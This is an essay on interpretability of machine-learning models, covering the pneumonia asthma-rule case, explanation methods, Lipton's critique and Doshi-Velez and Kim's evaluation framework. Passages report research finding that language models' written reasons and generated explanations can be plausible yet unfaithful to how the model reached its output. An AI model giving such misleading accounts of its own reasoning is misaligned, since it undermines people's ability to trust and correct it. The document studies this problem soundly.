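# Interpretability as a practical safety tool: the argument that explanations of AI models must be useful, not only plausible

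## What is an explanation of a model, and what is it for?

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which people can understand how or why a model produces its outputs. An explanation is anything shown to a person to make a model or one of its outputs understandable, such as a list of symptoms with weights or a heat map laid over an X-ray. Research on the subject grew quickly in the 2010s, as models too large for anyone to read came into use in medicine, lending and the courts. From 2016 on, critics objected that researchers often judged explanations by how convincing they looked. These critics proposed judging explanations by what they let people do, such as predict the model's outputs, make better decisions with its help or find its faults.

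Researchers disagree on the definition of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if its workings can be explained to a person in terms they understand, but this leaves open how much of the workings the person must understand. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, accept that this definition makes the source code of the Linux operating system interpretable, although it might overwhelm a developer. Under a stricter definition, a person must be able to work through the model's whole calculation in reasonable time, so Linux would not count as interpretable.

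### What a test score can hide

Most of the models in this debate are trained by supervised learning. Engineers collect examples for which they know the right answer, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs come close to those answers. The engineers hold some examples back from training as a test set, and the model's score on this set is the usual evidence that it works.

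A medical case shows how that evidence can mislead. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues trained models to predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that a hospital could admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. They had records of 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died, with 46 features for each patient, such as age, blood pressure and chest X-ray findings. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the remaining 4,352. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Their best model scored 0.857.

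The data came from a mid-1990s project that compared several learning methods on the same problem. One method produced if-then rules, including the strange rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule was correct for the patients in the records, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But using the rule to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous, because asthmatics are at much higher risk without that care. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which combine many simple calculations in a way that nobody could interpret. The team presumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, so it did not use them on patients.

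Tests on held-back patients would not have caught this. Those patients had received the same intensive care at the same hospitals, so a model with the asthma rule would score better on them than a model without it. The harm would begin only when a hospital acted on the predictions and sent asthmatic patients home. Lipton (2016) observes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that using the model would then invalidate it. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) said that a model trained on data from a million patients, with a test AUC of 0.95, is not safe to use unless a human expert can first understand and edit it.

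The same problem occurs outside hospitals. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94 percent of the messages held back from training, partly by using words such as "Posting", which comes from the message header. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group.

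### What the user sees

The most direct remedy is a transparent model, one whose workings a person can follow. Caruana and colleagues built theirs out of graphs, one for each feature. A doctor finds the patient's age on the horizontal axis of the age graph and reads the risk points off the vertical axis. The model adds the points from all 46 graphs, and from ten heat maps for pairs of features such as age and cancer, to a baseline of about −2.2. It then converts the sum s into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The baseline alone gives a risk of 10 percent. Age 86 adds 0.35 points, so a patient of that age whose other scores are all zero has a risk of about 14 percent. The asthma graph has a value below zero for patients with asthma, so a doctor can see that the model lowers their predicted risk. Lundberg and Lee (2017) remark in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*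 that the best explanation of a model this simple is the model itself.

This is not possible with larger models. ResNet, a well-known image classifier, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion operations on one image, according to *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). For such models, researchers rely on post-hoc explanations, which they produce after the model has been trained, without simplifying it. An explanation short enough to read must leave out most of the model's calculation, and the kinds of explanation differ in what they keep.

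Feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, makes many copies of one input, leaving out words or symptoms at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a short weighted sum to the results, giving the most importance to the copies closest to the original. In their example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu, and the doctor sees "sneeze" and "headache" marked as evidence for the diagnosis and "no fatigue" as evidence against it.

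SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, divides the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction among the features. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order, so that the shares add up exactly to the difference. For a model that is a weighted sum of independent features, each feature's share is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Suppose such a model gave asthma a weight of −0.3 and one patient in ten had asthma. Asthma's share would be −0.3 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.27 for a patient with asthma and +0.03 for everyone else.

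For an image, the scores form a saliency map, which highlights the regions that mattered for the answer. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed such maps from the network's gradient, which measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each pixel. A slower method is to cover one patch of the image at a time and observe how the output changes.

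A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the model to give another result. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have granted the loan at £45,000. The explanation doesn't describe the model's internals. For a pneumonia patient with asthma, a counterfactual might be "without asthma, the predicted risk would have been higher", and a doctor who read that would have reason to question the prediction.

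Explanation by example shows the user other cases, such as earlier tumours that the model treats as similar to the current one. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) looks for the training examples most responsible for a prediction. In the pneumonia case, these might be asthmatic patients who survived, and if their files mentioned intensive care, a reader could work out where the rule came from.

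Most people now encounter explanations of models as written reasons, because language models give reasons on request or write out steps before they answer, which is known as chain of thought. Many researchers treat these steps as an account of what the model did. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 217 based a central claim on that assumption. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did so.

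Finally, researchers describe a network's internal parts, which may be a whole layer, a single unit, or a direction in the space of the network's internal values that seems to stand for a concept. The user is usually a specialist, who might see the pictures that one unit responds to most strongly, with a label such as "wheel". Natural language autoencoders, a newer tool, describe internal states in sentences. Their developers score a description by how well the original state can be rebuilt from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) disputes that a high score makes a description an explanation.

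### Plausible, faithful and useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For example, the pneumonia model might rate a seventy-year-old woman with asthma as low risk, with a note that gives the reasons as normal temperature, normal breathing and no other serious disease. A doctor would find these reasons sensible. If the rating was actually low because of her asthma, the note would be plausible but unfaithful, and the doctor would send her home with more confidence than without the note.

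It is easy to build a system that writes such notes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe explanation generators that learn from explanations written by people, and point out that nothing in this training makes the text match the model's actual reasoning. In the pneumonia case, a generator that imitated doctors well would leave out the one fact about the model that a doctor needed to know, because no doctor writes that asthma protects against pneumonia.

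An explanation may be faithful to a model and still be false about the world. The asthma graph of Caruana and colleagues shows exactly how their model treats asthma, but it is badly misleading about the disease itself. They warn readers against taking any of the graphs as causal. The age graph, for example, has small jumps at 67 and 86, which might come from retirement, from the way doctors treat the very old, or from chance.

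An explanation can also be true without helping anyone decide what to do. A complete list of a network's parameters and operations is perfectly faithful, but a doctor could do nothing with it. A short, correct explanation can be just as useless if it tells the doctor something they already knew, such as that great age raises the risk of dying. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) make this point about the reasons that language models generate in *From Plausible to Actionable*, and ask researchers to test whether such reasons help anyone to act.

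An explanation is useful if people who have it perform measurably better at a stated task than people who do not. For the pneumonia model, the task might be to find and correct dangerous patterns. A researcher who sees the asthma graph can set it to zero or redraw it without changing the other graphs, because the model only adds up points. In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, which the 1990s project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care.

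This is encouraging but weak evidence of usefulness. The researchers already knew about the asthma rule, so finding it again proves little. The two new patterns are better evidence, although the paper presents them only as suspicions that need further investigation. No second group searched for faults without the graphs, so it is unclear how much the graphs helped.

Researchers disagree about whether an unfaithful explanation can be useful. Herrewijnen and colleagues think that nobody can safely act on one. Jacovi and Goldberg offer a hypothetical counterexample, a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model did. Each position seems right for a different task. The highlights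 would help someone who only has to decide whether to accept an answer, but they would point an engineer trying to repair the model to the wrong words.

### Who asks for explanations

The value of an explanation depends on who receives it and what that person has to do. A doctor must decide whether to accept a prediction about one patient, while an engineer wants to find the cause of a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which the patient's identification number turned out to predict the diagnosis. An explanation that lists the number as the top reason for a prediction makes this flaw easy to spot, though it is hard to see in the raw data.

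People affected by a decision need other things from an explanation. According to Wachter and colleagues, someone like a rejected loan applicant needs to understand the decision, have grounds for contesting it, and know what to change next time. The explanations applicants get may serve none of these needs well. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) argues that technical explanations suit developers and leave credit applicants with little they can act on. In a survey for *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants saw a chart of "What affected your score" for a sample applicant whom an AI system had scored and declined. They had to judge whether such charts held enough information to answer questions about an applicant's result.

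Regulators want evidence that a system is fair, robust and complies with the law. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) also includes insurers and advocacy groups among those who want this evidence. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but Zhang and colleagues note that this right is hard to secure if nobody knows how the system reached the decision.

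Safety researchers have a more general reason to want explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that many systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation, either because mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that the system works. Explanations are needed when the people who set the problem could not specify everything that matters. For a complex task, they argue, nobody can list in advance every situation in which the system might fail, so nobody can test them all. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty because engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, but not how much risk comes from a danger that no one has thought of.

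The pneumonia team of the 1990s was in this position. It knew several ways to remove the asthma pattern from the neural networks, such as retraining them without the asthmatic patients, but it could not know what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment, and a network might therefore recommend sending them home. The team had no evidence of such a pattern but could not rule it out, so it chose logistic regression, a simple weighted sum that it could read and correct. On one of the project's datasets, this meant accepting an AUC of 0.77 instead of the neural network's 0.86.

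## What did Lipton object to in 2016?

Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, presented *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* at a machine-learning workshop in 2016, and a revised version appeared in ACM Queue and Communications of the ACM in 2018. He objected that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what made them so. He reasoned that either everyone already agreed on what the word meant or it had no settled meaning, and his reading of the literature suggested the latter. Some researchers used it to mean that a person could follow the model's calculation, others that each of the model's parts made sense, and others only that the model came with a readable commentary.

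Kodratoff had already called interpretability ill-defined in 1994, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018). Lipton made the same complaint, but he also explained why people ask for interpretability and separated the properties that researchers had been grouping under that name.

### Why predictions are not enough

Computing accuracy and AUC requires only a model's predictions and the right answers. Lipton infers that anyone who has these scores and still wants an interpretation must care about something the scores don't measure. A firm that automates hiring, for example, wants choices that are productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a formula that engineers could add to the training objective. The scores are also inadequate when people use the model in conditions that differ from those that produced its training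 data.

Lipton found five aims behind the demand for interpretability. One is trust, which many papers mention but he considers unclear. If trust is only confidence that a model predicts well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretation adds nothing. But a police department might trust a model to forecast crime accurately and still not trust it to account for racial bias in its data, or for the effect of sending more patrols to the same neighbourhoods. Trust can also mean willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong. Lipton argues that handing over control is not expected to make outcomes worse if the model fails only on cases that people also get wrong, but that human supervision is still useful if it fails on cases that people find easy.

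Another aim is to learn about causes. A simple regression might show a strong association between the drug thalidomide and birth defects. A third factor could explain the association, so the model supplies only a hypothesis, which scientists then have to test.

Lipton uses "transferability" to mean that a model keeps working when conditions change. His examples include the asthma rule and credit scoring. The American company FICO trains its scoring models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the inputs, by requesting higher credit limits without spending more, which may make the score a worse predictor of repayment. This example complicates the case for transparency, because borrowers can manipulate a score more easily when they know what goes into it.

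Lipton had met the problem in his own research. In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) trained models to recognise 128 diagnoses from 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit. One neural network was given only which measurements the staff had taken each hour, not the results. Its AUC, pooled over all the diagnoses, was 0.841, compared with 0.873 for the best network that was also given the results. Predicting only how common each diagnosis is would score 0.713. Much of the predictive signal therefore came from the staff's habits in choosing what to measure, and Lipton, Kale and Wetzel warn of the same danger as with the asthma rule.

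Informativeness, the fourth aim, applies when a person makes the decision and the model only assists. A diagnostic model might show a doctor similar past cases, which could help even if they don't explain how the model works.

The last aim is fair and ethical decision-making. Courts use predictions of reoffending when they decide whom to release, and a high AUC gives little assurance that those predictions do not discriminate by race. People may also want to contest decisions made about them. Lipton gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who finds that the decision was based on a false premise and hopes to overturn it. The applicant can do this only if the explanation includes a premise they can check and the lender is willing to change the decision if that premise is wrong. A chart that shows only "debt ratio: high impact" isn't enough, because it omits the figure the lender used.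 Lipton noted that little of the published work on interpretability addressed contestability.

### Three senses of transparency

Lipton divides the proposed solutions into transparency and post-hoc interpretation, and he distinguishes three senses of transparency.

Simulatability, the strict standard that Linux failed, requires that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Lipton writes that most people could do this for a linear model with 20 parameters, but few would claim to be able to contemplate a thousand at once. He later added that the size of a model and the work needed for one prediction can differ greatly. A decision tree ten yes-or-no questions deep can contain 1,023 questions, but any one patient passes through only ten, so a doctor could check a single prediction without being able to grasp the whole tree.

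Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns that such explanations can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on which other features the model includes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 800 of 1,000 old people have had the vaccine, and that 10 percent of the vaccinated and 20 percent of the others catch flu. Among 1,000 young people, 200 have had it, and the rates are 2 and 4 percent. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups, but 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu and only 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are old. A model would therefore give vaccination a positive weight if it left out age and a negative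 weight if it included it.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training process. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on new data. They had no such proof for deep networks. A company that retrains its model automatically may find the proof reassuring, but a doctor can't use it to learn anything about a particular patient.

With these distinctions, Lipton disputes the common belief that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. Consider a linear model with 5,000 engineered features, meaning quantities that engineers have computed from the raw data. One prediction takes 5,000 multiplications, or about 83 minutes at one per second. Now take a very small network whose inputs are degrees of fever, f, and age in decades, a. It computes two intermediate values:

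h₁ = max(0, f + 0.5a − 4)

h₂ = max(0, −f + 0.5a − 1)

The network's score is s = 2h₁ − h₂ − 3. For a 70-year-old patient with two degrees of fever, h₁ is 1.5, h₂ is 0.5 and s is −0.5, which the formula from the pneumonia model converts to a risk of 38 percent. This calculation takes six multiplications, so unlike the linear model, the network is simulatable. It may still fail the decomposability test, because h₂ is largest for old patients without fever and may not match any medical concept.

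Networks in practical use are far larger than this, so Lipton compares real models on decomposability. In the intensive-care study, the team turned 13 measurements into 1,040 features for a linear model, such as the slope of a line fitted to the first 12 hours of readings. This model reached an AUC of 0.847. A linear model using lightly processed readings reached at most 0.824, and the best network reached 0.873 using hourly readings with markers for missing values. Lipton concludes that linear models can approach the performance of such networks only by giving up decomposability.

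I̶n̶ ̶f̶a̶c̶t̶ the study supports a weaker conclusion.

The network has two layers of 128 units each, and nobody can give an intuitive meaning to all of its weights, so it fails Lipton's definition of decomposability. Only its inputs are easy to read. Many of the linear model's features also make sense individually, and Lipton and colleagues say they tried to keep those for missing data simple and intuitive. The greater obstacle is that there are so many features and that they overlap, as the mean and median of the same readings do. Lipton had described this problem in *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015), an essay for the website KDnuggets. A diabetes model that includes a patient's blood glucose may put less weight on sugar intake, so a small weight does not mean that sugar is harmless.

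### Explanations after the fact

Lipton's category of post-hoc interpretation includes written explanations, visualisations of what a network has learned, local explanations of single predictions, and explanations that point to similar examples. He thinks people are interpretable only in this sense, since the way someone makes a decision may differ from the way they explain it. Post-hoc explanations let engineers keep an opaque model without losing any of its predictive power.

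Lipton objected that nobody had said what would make an explanation correct. One of his examples is a text generator that learned from human players' explanations, like those that Jacovi and Goldberg criticise. Another is a project in which researchers altered pictures to activate chosen parts of an image network more strongly. Dog faces appeared throughout, probably because the network had trained on many animal pictures. This hints at what the network has learned, but it is hard to say what result would have counted as a failure.

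Local explanations have a similar problem. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map. LIME's explanation of an image depends on how the user divides the image into patches, and nobody can say which division is right without a defined objective. In the 2018 version, he wrote that the literature on written explanations had "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanation they preferred.

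### What Lipton concluded

Lipton's main demand is that any claim about interpretability specify a definition. Researchers who claim that a model is transparent in some sense can show this directly. Those who offer a post-hoc explanation should state a clear objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it. Linear models are therefore not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, since the comparison depends on the definition.

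He also warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy subjective demands may, deliberately or not, produce explanations that are plausible but misleading. He compares this to hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists had found that praise for "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

Finally, transparency may reduce predictive power. Winning doctors' trust with transparent models could conflict with the longer-term goal of better health care, so Lipton wants anyone who accepts a less accurate model to have a better reason than institutional resistance to new methods. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who advocates transparent models, argues that the supposedly necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth,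 particularly where the data have meaningful features. The two positions are compatible, because Lipton claims only that transparency and accuracy sometimes conflict.

### Asking the doctor

A year later, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) considered the people for whom researchers demanded explanations. The title refers to the standard justification for the field, that doctors will refuse a neural network's diagnosis unless they know the reasons for it. Lipton asks what doctors won't accept, what they want instead, and whether that is reasonable and feasible. If borrowers insisted that whoever judges their application must understand what a loan is, no interpretation technique could satisfy them, because a supervised model has no such understanding.

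Lipton is equally critical of people who dismiss the field because human decisions are not interpretable either. He points out that every speaker at the conference could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California. People can explain their actions in terms of how the world works, which a linear model cannot do, but nobody can inspect their reasoning as a short list of weights. He thinks both sides argue without settling on a definition of interpretability, and few researchers had asked doctors what they wanted.

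In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) asked ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto about imaginary tools, such as an alarm for a cardiac arrest that the doctor had not suspected. The clinicians wanted to know which features had driven the prediction and how certain the model was, and they saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. They did not find similar past cases, Lipton's example of informativeness, appealing when time was short. The sample was small, and because the tools were hypothetical, the clinicians could only describe what they expected to need, which may differ from what would help them.

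Doctors in at least one hospital worked with a model that gave no reasons for its output. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch, a neural network that estimates every hour how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. A nurse phones the emergency doctor about high-risk patients, and the doctor decides on treatment. The developers didn't deliberately try to explain the output, partly because the recommended treatment is the same whatever the cause. To gain the staff's trust, they tested the model on the hospital's own records, presented its successes and failures at meetings, and involved clinicians in the design. This is evidence that doctors will accept an unexplained model under some conditions, though the account comes from the team that built the tool. The clinical trial was still under way, so the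 paper doesn't show whether patients benefited.

More recent figures also suggest that doctors can come to accept AI for reasons other than explanation. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, over 80 percent of 1,692 physicians used AI professionally, and 88 percent said that validation of safety and efficacy was important for adopting AI. However, they used it mostly for documentation and summaries, which a doctor can often check directly.

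### Does a vague word make the methods useless?

Lipton showed that many claims of interpretability were untestable because the papers did not say what would count against them. His argument does not establish that the methods are useless or that people could do without them. The philosopher Maya Krishnan defended the latter, stronger position in 2020. A doctor who notices the asthma rule on a graph can act on it whether or not researchers agree on a definition of interpretability. Sepsis also lacks a single standard definition, as Sendak and colleagues point out, yet hospitals treat it and can count how many patients survive.

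In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt called interpretability a "suitcase word", one that packs together several meanings. They allowed that such words can name a shared aspiration, but said the words cause confusion in technical arguments, where two papers may seem to discuss the same thing while using one word for different concepts.

The confusion over terms has continued. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes similar disputes in research on the internal workings of language models. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026), Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler use "interpretability" for understanding a model's structure and "explainability" for connecting it to scientific knowledge. They call it an open question whether these are good definitions.

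Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, measured how common the problem is by having a language model answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. While 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, only 11 percent formally defined what an explanation was meant to achieve, and 11 percent included a study with users. These figures are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88 percent of the 25 answers they checked. The figures may also overstate how many papers ignore Lipton's demand, because a precise definition in ordinary words would satisfy it.

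The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 44 percent did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, but 76 percent said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. They may be right, although people who found explanations useful were perhaps more likely to answer the survey. Nobody can settle the question without a way to measure the benefit.

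Lipton asks for evidence that a post-hoc explanation meets its objective, but doesn't say what evidence would be enough. If the objective were to reveal racial bias in a police model, researchers would still have to decide who should look for the bias, what to compare the explanation against, and how much better people should do with it. Even transparency is harder to show directly than he suggests. Simulatability depends on what a person can work through in reasonable time, and finding that out requires an experiment with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim addressed measurement in 2017 by proposing three levels of evaluation.

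## How did Doshi-Velez and Kim propose to measure interpretability, and who followed?

In 2017, researchers typically supported claims of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system worked in an application and inferred that it must be interpretable. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short rule lists, and then searched for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim, of Harvard University and Google Brain, wrote that both approaches largely rely on "you'll know it when you see it". They thought this was a reasonable first check, because people are the right judges of what people can understand. But it cannot show whether all short rule lists are equally interpretable, or how a model with few features compares with one that relies on a few typical cases.

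### Incomplete problems

Doshi-Velez and Kim based their proposals on the premise that people need explanations when a problem is incompletely specified. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) used the asthma rule as an example in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial based on the paper. In that case, the goal of predicting the deaths in the hospitals' records left out what would happen to asthmatic patients who did not get intensive care.

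Uncertainty differs from incompleteness because engineers can calculate the variance it adds. A death rate of 11 percent measured on 4,352 patients has a standard error, the typical size of an error due to chance, of about half a percentage point. Four times as many patients would halve it. But more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the asthma rule, because incompleteness adds a bias that nobody has measured.

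Doshi-Velez and Kim exempt some systems from explanation, including aircraft collision avoidance. A mistake there can kill hundreds of people, so the reason for the exemption must be the system's long record of satisfactory use. A new medical system has no such record, and a test score cannot replace one, as the pneumonia networks showed. People have to use a high-stakes system before it can qualify for the exemption, and the paper gives no guidance on how to do that safely.

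Doshi-Velez and Kim describe scenarios in which a problem is incompletely specified. Scientists cannot state in advance what would count as knowledge. A lender may want fair decisions, but fairness can be too abstract to encode, and some biases are discovered only later. A model may be optimised for a proxy instead of the real goal, as when a clinical system optimises cholesterol without accounting for whether patients will keep to the treatment. Two well-defined aims, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict, and people then have to weigh them case by case.

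The remaining scenario is safety, where engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Testing the system on every possible input may be infeasible, and even then people might not recognise every bad output. If each of the pneumonia model's 46 features had only two possible values, there would be 2⁴⁶ different patients, or about 70 trillion. A computer that scored a million of them per second would finish in a little over two years, but a doctor who checked one prediction per second would need 2.2 million years. With the asthma graph, the doctor can instead check one rule that applies to half of these patients.

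This argument establishes a need for some way to make the effects of incompleteness visible, but it does not show that explanations meet that need. Doshi-Velez and Kim call explanation one of several ways to do this, and whether a particular explanation succeeds has to be measured.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation, which differ in whether people take part and how realistic the task is. Suppose a hospital is considering a decision aid for pneumonia that recommends either admission or treatment at home and lists the factors behind each recommendation.

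In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. For example, some doctors would see only the aid's recommendation, while others would also see the factors behind it. The researchers would count harmful decisions in each group, such as sending home an asthmatic patient who needed intensive care. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow a shortened task, such as judging written cases, which makes it easier to recruit doctors. They recommend comparing the aid's explanations with ones written by people. If a colleague's note helps doctors more than the list of factors does, the aid's explanations could be improved.

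This level gives the strongest evidence because it measures what the hospital wants the aid to achieve, but it is also the most expensive. If doctors made harmful decisions in 10 percent of cases and the explanation lowered this to 8 percent, a study would need about 3,200 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The result might not hold for another disease or for less experienced doctors.

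A human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that lay people can do. They cost less than doctors and are easier to recruit in large numbers. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this level when the intended users are hard to reach, or when the question is general, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. They require the simplified task to keep the essence of the real one. Ideally, the result depends only on the quality of the explanation, regardless of whether the model's prediction was correct.

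Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tests of this kind. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and say what change to the input would produce a different output.

For example, suppose the aid adds up risk points and recommends admission if the total is above −2, which corresponds to a risk of about 12 percent. The explanation shows a baseline of −2.2, plus 0.35 for the patient's age and minus 0.3 for asthma. In forward simulation, a participant should add these to get −2.15 and predict that the aid will recommend treatment at home. In counterfactual simulation, one correct answer is that the aid would recommend admission if the patient did not have asthma, because the total would be −1.85.

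Forced choice is the easiest of these tests to run, but it measures only which explanation people prefer, and they may prefer the more plausible one. The two simulation tests have right answers, so they can show whether people understand the model, but not whether they would notice that it is dangerous. In the example, a participant could answer every question correctly without questioning why the model treats asthma as a reason to keep patients out of hospital.

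A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers instead compute a proxy for the explanation's quality. They might report that the aid now lists four factors per patient instead of nine, with the same AUC. This is inexpensive and easy to repeat, but the proxy may not track the explanation's quality. If asthma was one of the five dropped factors, the measure would improve even though the doctor lost the only warning. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or the proxy. They also accept it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

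Researchers can choose any level of evaluation that matches their claim. A team that claims its explanations help doctors treat pneumonia should test them with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. If a team claims only to have found a better algorithm for producing short rule lists, it can report how short they are. Doshi-Velez and Kim compare a mismatch to a paper about reliability that reports only accuracy.

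Some researchers doubt that studies with people are better evidence. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) collect their objections in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. Many studies recruit participants through online platforms that pay poorly, and other teams can rarely replicate the results. Small changes in a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could test. Participants also tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which puts a method at a disadvantage if its explanations are faithful but strange. This last objection is serious against forced choice but weaker against forward simulation, where participants do well only if they predict what the model does.

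### The matrix of tasks and methods

The cheaper levels are informative only if their results agree with those from real applications. To find out when they do, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell would record a measured result, such as how well a decision tree of depth less than four helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

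They hoped that a few hidden factors would explain the pattern of results. One way to look for them is matrix factorisation, which streaming services use to recommend films. It gives each task i a few numbers u and each method j a few numbers v, chosen so that their products add up to approximately the measured result M:

M(i, j) ≈ u₁(i) × v₁(j) + u₂(i) × v₂(j) + …

As an invented example, suppose there are two factors, which researchers interpret as speed and overview. A bedside decision has the values 0.9 and 0.1 on these factors, and an audit for racial bias has 0.1 and 0.9. A short rule list has 0.8 and 0.3, and a full set of graphs has 0.2 and 0.9. The rule list would score 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 at the bedside but only 0.35 in the audit, while the graphs would score 0.27 and 0.83. A team with a new task could test just these two methods, solve for the task's two values, and predict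 how well every other method in the matrix would work.

Doshi-Velez and Kim guessed what the factors might be. Tasks might differ in whether the user needs to understand the whole model or one decision, how much time and expertise the user has, and which part of the problem is incomplete and how badly. Explanations might differ in their basic units, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call cognitive chunks. A chunk could be a raw measurement, a typical case, or a concept such as "neurological disorder" that groups several diseases. Explanations might also differ in how many chunks they contain, how the chunks combine, and whether the explanation includes probabilities.

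Filling in the matrix would be expensive, because every cell requires an experiment in a real application. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for shared collections of test problems, such as clinical cases in which the doctor has information about the patient that the model lacks, and for experts who had agreed to work as evaluators. Nobody appears to have built the matrix, and Naik and Turán (2020) still described it as a proposal in *Explanation from Specification*. They suggested starting from the factors instead, by asking users what type of explanation they need and then designing a method to produce it. A chemist, for instance, might want a molecule's classification explained by the substructures it contains.

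Some work has studied the factors themselves. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), a team that included both Doshi-Velez and Kim, recruited 900 people online for the experiments in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Some participants dealt with medicines and others with recipes, all for aliens, so that nobody's medical knowledge or taste in food could affect the answers. In the medical version, people saw an alien's symptoms and a set of if-then rules, which the researchers had written by hand to resemble the output of a machine-learning system. Participants had to choose a suitable drug, check a recommended one, or decide whether changing one symptom would change the verdict on the recommendation.

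Each newly defined concept, such as a name for a combination of symptoms, added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra line of rules added about one second. Repeating the same symptom in more rules made no significant difference. Naming a recurring combination, instead of spelling it out each time, made people about 13 seconds slower with medicines and 8 seconds slower with recipes, although the team had expected it to make them faster. A proxy that counted only lines would have missed most of this slowdown.

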